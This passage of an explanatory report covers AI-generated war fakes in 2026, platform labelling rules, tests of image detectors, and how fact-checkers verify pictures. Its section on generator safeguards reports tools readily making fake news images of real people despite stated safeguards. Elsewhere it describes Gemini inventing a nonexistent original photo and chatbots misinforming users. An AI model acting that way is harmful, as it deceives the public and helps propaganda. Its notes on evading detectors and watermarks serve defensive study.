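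The Times count can't settle the question by itself. Nobody knows how many misleading pictures of the war people posted in those two weeks, so 110 could be a large share of them or a tiny one. Jewish News reported in *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* that Full Fact had identified at least 20 widely shared false or misleading visuals and warned that these were only a fraction of what was circulating. There is also no count from 2023 that used the Times's method.

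Any such count also overrepresents fakes that people can recognise. Hagin told PolitiFact that fabrications were becoming harder to identify, even for seasoned experts. A blurry, undramatic and plausible fake of a damaged street might never be counted. The action-film look that the Times described may therefore partly reflect which fakes people catch.

View counts are a poor guide to belief because they don't distinguish people who recognize a fake from people who believe it. Several people who commented on the Haifa video wrote that it was AI-generated, but a user who asked for its removal complained that Meta was allowing "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the scene was invented. The 2026 numbers therefore don't refute Simon and colleagues' argument that more fakes would have little influence on what people consume and believe. Showing that they were wrong about war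 would require measuring what viewers believed and comparing it with what recycled footage would have led them to believe.

They took comfort in the fact that most people rely on mainstream outlets, but that argument is weaker now because doubtful images reached those outlets through their own suppliers in 2026. Der Spiegel removed several SalamPix pictures from its coverage of Iran, and Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and the broadcaster WDR were also affected. An Iranian photographer admitted to feeding pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform into the supply chain without labelling their source. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, also withdrew SalamPix material. DW adds that some of the images were digitally altered rather than generated with AI.

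Mahsa Alimardani told PolitiFact that the Iranian government had illustrated real deaths with fabricated pictures, and that exposing the fakes helped people who denied the bombing had happened. In this case, Iran's own propaganda helped its opponents benefit from the liar's dividend.

AI fakes can also be recycled as footage of new events. In September 2026, people shared a video of a burning American aircraft carrier as news of a new Iranian strike. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) found that the AI-generated clip had been online since at least March.

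### X stops paying for some fakes

X pays some of its users according to how many people see their posts, so a fake video of a missile strike can earn money. On 3 March 2026 Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, announced that anyone who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it will lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, this was the platform's first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content.

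The rule doesn't cover still images or penalise users outside the payment programme. 404 Media points out in *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) that it also doesn't stop anyone from sharing the videos. Users in the programme can presumably still earn money from fakes if they disclose that they are AI-generated.

X relies on Community Notes and on metadata or other signals from AI tools to find violations. People can remove metadata, and Brookings reports that few notes get enough support to appear under a post. Notes can also be wrong. In 2023, one labeled a real war photograph AI-generated. A similar mistake about a genuine video could cost an honest user three months of income.

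The rule showed little sign of working at first. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were still "flooded" with AI-generated war content. An AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account eligible for payment, drew more views than Bier's announcement. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. In November the company began testing automatic detection and tagging of AI-generated posts, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

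### Labels on Meta, YouTube and TikTok

Meta removes misinformation when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. For other AI fakes it relies mainly on labels. It automatically adds an "AI Info" label to still images whose metadata identifies them as AI-made, but at the time of the Haifa case it couldn't do this for video or audio, where the label depended on the uploader's disclosure. Two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", are for material that could seriously deceive the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply them.

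The Haifa video got past every part of this system. On 15 June 2025 a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that posed as a news outlet presented it as live footage. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never prioritised it for human review. Another system sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never got to it. AFP had debunked a very similar video, but Meta applies a fact-check's rating only to identical and near-identical copies, and the text laid over this one may have prevented a match. The video got more than 700,000 views.

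Meta's policy staff looked at the video only after the Oversight Board selected the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, which took down the page and the video. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label.

This is a single case that the Board chose, so it can't show how often Meta's system fails. But the Board also found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks later, all without labels. A rule that depends on disclosure was unlikely to catch someone pretending to be a news outlet. Even the strongest label wouldn't have automatically reduced the video's reach. Users who tried to reshare it would have seen a pop-up, which some Board members thought wasn't enough.

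The Board published its decision, with seven recommendations, on 10 March 2026, during the new war. Meta replied on 8 May. It declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content and said that its existing crisis procedures met another recommendation. It described three more, on provenance records, watermarks and detection tools, as partly implemented. It was still assessing whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and explain its penalties for failing to disclose. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that some earlier recommendations have stayed under assessment for more than two years.

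PolitiFact reports that Meta also removed an influence operation linked to Iran. Instagram, which Meta owns, expanded enforcement of its AI labels in December 2026, though Hutchinson (2026) says in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the change puts more of the responsibility on creators.

YouTube and TikTok also ask creators to label AI-made material, according to Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*. In 2026, YouTube began to label some undisclosed photorealistic AI content automatically, according to Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026). The dozens of unlabelled Sora videos that Myers and Thompson found on YouTube date from 2025, so they show why YouTube needed a stronger system, but not whether the new one works. The Haifa video seems to have started on TikTok, where a label would have had to be added before users copied the clip to Facebook,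 Instagram and X.

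## Testing the detectors, and how fact-checkers work

When a platform hasn't labelled a suspicious picture, anyone can upload it to an AI detector and get an answer in seconds, often as a percentage likelihood that AI made it. Developers train these tools on huge collections of AI-generated images to detect patterns that generators tend to leave in the pixels, such as unusual sharpness or contrast. The tools don't check whether the scene makes sense. In 2023, several detectors failed to flag a Midjourney picture of Elon Musk embracing a lifelike robot, although the robot alone would make most people suspicious.

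### Five detectors in 2023

The Musk picture was part of Thompson and Hsu's first test. For The New York Times' *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?*, they ran more than 100 AI-generated images and real photographs through five detection services. The services often caught images that might fool a person, but their accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the file. All five misjudged an aged-looking Midjourney portrait of a giant Neanderthal beside an ordinary couple. One of them, Hive, got it right when given a higher-resolution copy. Hive's co-founder, Kevin Guo, said in the NZ Herald's version of the article that shrinking or distorting an image alters the pixels, so the signal in them disappears.

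Adding a little nearly invisible grain made Hive and other detectors label fakes as real. This is a serious weakness for anyone checking war pictures, because people copy, crop and shrink images as they pass them on.

The detectors also mistook real photographs for AI-generated images. Many of them, but not all, recognised a Times photographer's portrait of President Biden at Gettysburg as genuine. Sensity caught most of the AI images but labelled many real photographs as AI-generated. Illuminarty was right about most real photographs but caught only about half of the fakes, and its makers said they had designed it cautiously to avoid falsely accusing artists. Any detector that produces a score involves this trade-off, because someone has to choose the score at which it calls an image AI-generated. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also mislabels more real photographs.

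### More than a dozen tools in 2026

Thompson's second test, in February 2026, covered video, speech and music as well as still images. Many of the tools quickly identified a picture of two people laughing as AI-generated, but ChatGPT didn't recognise the image, which it had made moments earlier. The tools had more trouble with an image of a fictional seaside port, which had few visible flaws. Thompson suggested that developers may have trained some detectors mostly on faces, for use in security and fraud prevention.

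Seven of the tools could check audio, and the results were good. The best two, Sensity and Resemble.ai, identified AI-generated voices and music with high confidence even after heavy alteration. Only a few tools could analyse video, with mixed results. Overall, the tools did better on real images than on fakes. Most missed the AI alterations in Thompson's own examples, as they had with the White House's picture of the arrested woman.

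The good results on real images probably reflect some progress since 2023, but comparing the two tests doesn't show how much. They used different tools and different images, and generators had improved a great deal in between. A detector could have become much better and still have missed as many fakes. The tests also used different measures of size. A scan is one file run through one tool, so 100 images and five services would make 500 scans, while 1,000 scans spread over more than a dozen tools come to roughly 80 per tool.

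Several detector companies told Thompson that they were about to release major updates. In its own check, AI or Not found that its newest model caught the fakes its public model had missed. Such gains may not last. As the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin told the Times in 2023, people use better detectors to build better generators.

### What a flag is worth

Thompson concluded that detectors can help confirm a suspicion but are hard to rely on for a definitive ruling.

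Suppose 2,000 pictures of a war are circulating, 100 of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real pictures. These numbers are invented, but a detector this good would be respectable. It would flag 90 fakes and 95 of the 1,900 real pictures, so just over half of its 185 flags would be wrong.

This happens because real pictures outnumber fakes by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many false positives. If *p* is the share of pictures that are fake, *d* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

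share of flags that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]

The answer is 51% when *p* is 5%, but only about 5% when *p* is 50%. A flag from the same detector is therefore far more likely to be correct when there was already good reason to suspect the picture, for instance because it came from an account that had posted fakes before. Someone who runs every upsetting war photograph through a detector will mostly be testing real ones.

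The example also shows that an advertised accuracy figure can mean little. This detector correctly identifies 1,895 of the 2,000 pictures, or just under 95%, but a program that called every picture real would correctly identify 1,900.

### NewsGuard's test on war photographs

In NewsGuard's *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) measured false positives on pictures from the 2026 war with Iran. They took 15 authentic images from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to edit each one in two ways. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred unnecessary parts of the background. The heavy edit changed the picture's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a ship. They put all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted any score of 50% or more as a flag.

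| Detector | Real images flagged | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% | 12 of 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% | 14 of 15 |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% | 15 of 15 |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | 9 of 15, or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 5 of 15 |

NewsGuard gives two figures for Hive's performance on heavily edited images, and they don't agree, since 73% would be 11 of 15. By either figure, the two detectors that never flagged a real photograph were the worst at catching serious alterations. The same trade-off separated Sensity from Illuminarty in 2023.

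Together, the five tools flagged real images 13% of the time. At that rate, the detector in the example above would flag about 253 real pictures along with the 90 fakes.

Three of the tools flagged at least 80% of the heavy edits and at least 80% of the light ones. Their results on heavy edits look much better than Thompson's finding that most detectors missed alterations. But the tools seem to pick up almost any trace of AI editing, so they are little help in telling a brightened photograph from an invented attack.

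Fifteen photographs are a small sample. A detector that wrongly flags one real picture in ten would still make no mistakes on 15 real ones about a fifth of the time. Hive, which had a clean record on the photographs, rated Netanyahu's genuine café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users presented the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background caused the error. Their test included no wholly AI-generated images, so it can't show whether detectors had got better at catching them since February.

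ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false positives, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. The charred-body photograph was both compressed and partly blurred.

Checking an image with a second detector often doesn't help. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool gave a different result from the rest. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since poor image quality can cause errors in several tools at once.

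### Would the generators refuse?

Fact-checkers would have less to do if image generators refused to depict real people in invented news. After Maduro's capture, The New York Times tested whether several generators would depict his arrest. Particle.news' *AI-Generated Images Swarm Maduro Coverage After Capture, Prompting Wave of Debunks* reports that most of them, including Google's Gemini, X's Grok and models from OpenAI, quickly produced convincing images despite their makers' stated safeguards. The summary doesn't name a reporter, so Thompson may not have run the test.

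Other tests also found gaps of varying size in image generators' safeguards. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures, and Sora was highly restricted. NewsGuard found that Google's Nano Banana Pro made realistic pictures of Fox News and CNN broadcasts that never happened, usually within seconds.

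The safeguards had hardly improved by the autumn. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) of the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, repeated a spring test of six image generators using false election claims. They found real safety improvements at only one company. Even if five of the six generators had strict rules, a determined forger could use the sixth.

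### Checking one picture of Maduro

Full Fact needed several pieces of evidence to check the picture of Maduro being led from a plane by men in military fatigues. Google's reverse image search labelled some copies "made with Google AI", meaning that it had found a SynthID watermark. Other copies produced no such message but showed the same scene, with "DEA" on one man's chest, a US flag on another's uniform and a white plane behind them. Full Fact concluded that they were all the same image and that somebody had probably cropped, filtered or rephotographed the copies without a watermark. Hany Farid confirmed that heavy editing can damage or remove SynthID.

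The watermark proved that Google's AI had been involved, but Google has said that SynthID can't show whether its tools made a whole picture or changed an existing one. The watermark alone couldn't rule out that this was a real photograph someone had brightened.

That became much less likely when Tal Hagin traced the picture to Ian Weber, the X user who said he had made it with AI. People sometimes take credit for things they didn't make, so his claim needed support. Siwei Lyu, the forensics specialist, found odd reflections and textures typical of AI generation.

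Fact-checkers also compared the picture with real ones. Footage of Maduro's arrival in the United States shows him at night, surrounded by people in black jackets. PolitiFact found an authentic picture of him in a light blue jacket with Terry Cole, the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, who wasn't wearing fatigues either. The date mattered because daylight pictures from 5 January do show Maduro beside people in military gear, but some copies of the fake were dated 3 January.

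Fact-checkers can't make those comparisons until real pictures exist, so a watermark is particularly useful in the hours before then. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* describes how members of a European fact-checking network used SynthID to expose fake pictures of the capture hours before the White House released a real one.

Sometimes fact-checkers can show only that a picture doesn't come from its claimed source. In *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026), Lead Stories looked up another image, supposedly an official photo of Maduro in pyjamas, in a Google tool that shows where a picture has appeared. The tool listed no credible news organisation, government site or verified official as the original source. This is good evidence that the photo wasn't official, but it doesn't establish how the picture was made.

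### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is usually better evidence than a detector's score, because the generator's maker added it deliberately and the checker doesn't have to guess from the pixels. A checker can conclude little from a missing watermark, though. Google opened SynthID.com to the public on 7 October 2026, and the site recognises images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok. The site found no watermark and displayed a note that a company outside the scheme might have made the image. A reader who skips that note may take the result as proof that the picture is real.

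The coverage also has gaps. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), SynthID can fail after heavy compression or filtering, and it once missed a Google AI image that someone had photographed on a screen. Some tools are advertised as able to remove the watermark. OpenAI's checker handled only still images and audio that summer, and it can't find watermarks in pictures made before OpenAI began adding them. Meta uses a separate watermark called Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped, which is one of the most common edits people make before posting a picture.

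C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance records, attaches information to a file about where it came from and how it was edited. This record can help show that a photograph is real, as well as expose a fake. But a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and websites and users can remove it. Many genuine photographs never had one, so a missing record is no reason to doubt a picture from Gaza or Tehran.

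Asking a chatbot whether a picture looks real is different from checking it for a watermark, though both can happen in the same chat window. The watermark result can be correct even when the chatbot's explanation is made up. Gemini correctly told Novak that a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, was AI-generated or edited. It then described an original photograph from March 2024, without Grimace, which Novak could not find and believes never existed.

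Most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested in 2026 couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false information about fakes circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published its own findings.

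Thompson found fewest tools for video. In summer 2026, Nvidia introduced a video detector that doesn't need a watermark. It looks for statistical traces in each frame and scores the whole clip. Nvidia intends it for newsrooms and content moderators. EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the demonstration version.

### Location and other footage

When there is no watermark or provenance record, fact-checkers go back to methods that predate image generators. PolitiFact's guide to the Iran war, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), recommends taking a still from a video and searching for earlier copies. This method showed that an explosion X users had linked to the war was the 2015 chemical warehouse disaster in Tianjin, China.

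Fact-checkers can also expose AI-generated scenes by comparing them with the real location. PolitiFact compared a video of the supposedly sunken USS Abraham Lincoln with real photographs of the carrier and found that the runway lines didn't match. Fact-checkers can look up shop and street signs on a map, since generated signs are often illegible or name places that don't exist.

Fact-checkers also look for other witnesses. A video is suspicious if it is the only one showing a huge event that many people should have seen, although in a war other footage may be missing just because the networks are down. A second angle can also clear a real picture of suspicion, as Hamid Vakili's photographs did for Erfan Kouchari's in Tehran.

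These methods also have limits. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* describes the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023. Several newsrooms at first cited the Gaza health ministry's statement blaming an Israeli strike. Specialist teams then analysed bystanders' videos of the blast. Some of their findings contradicted one another, and several contained errors or were inconclusive. The videos showed a burning hospital complex but couldn't establish who was responsible.
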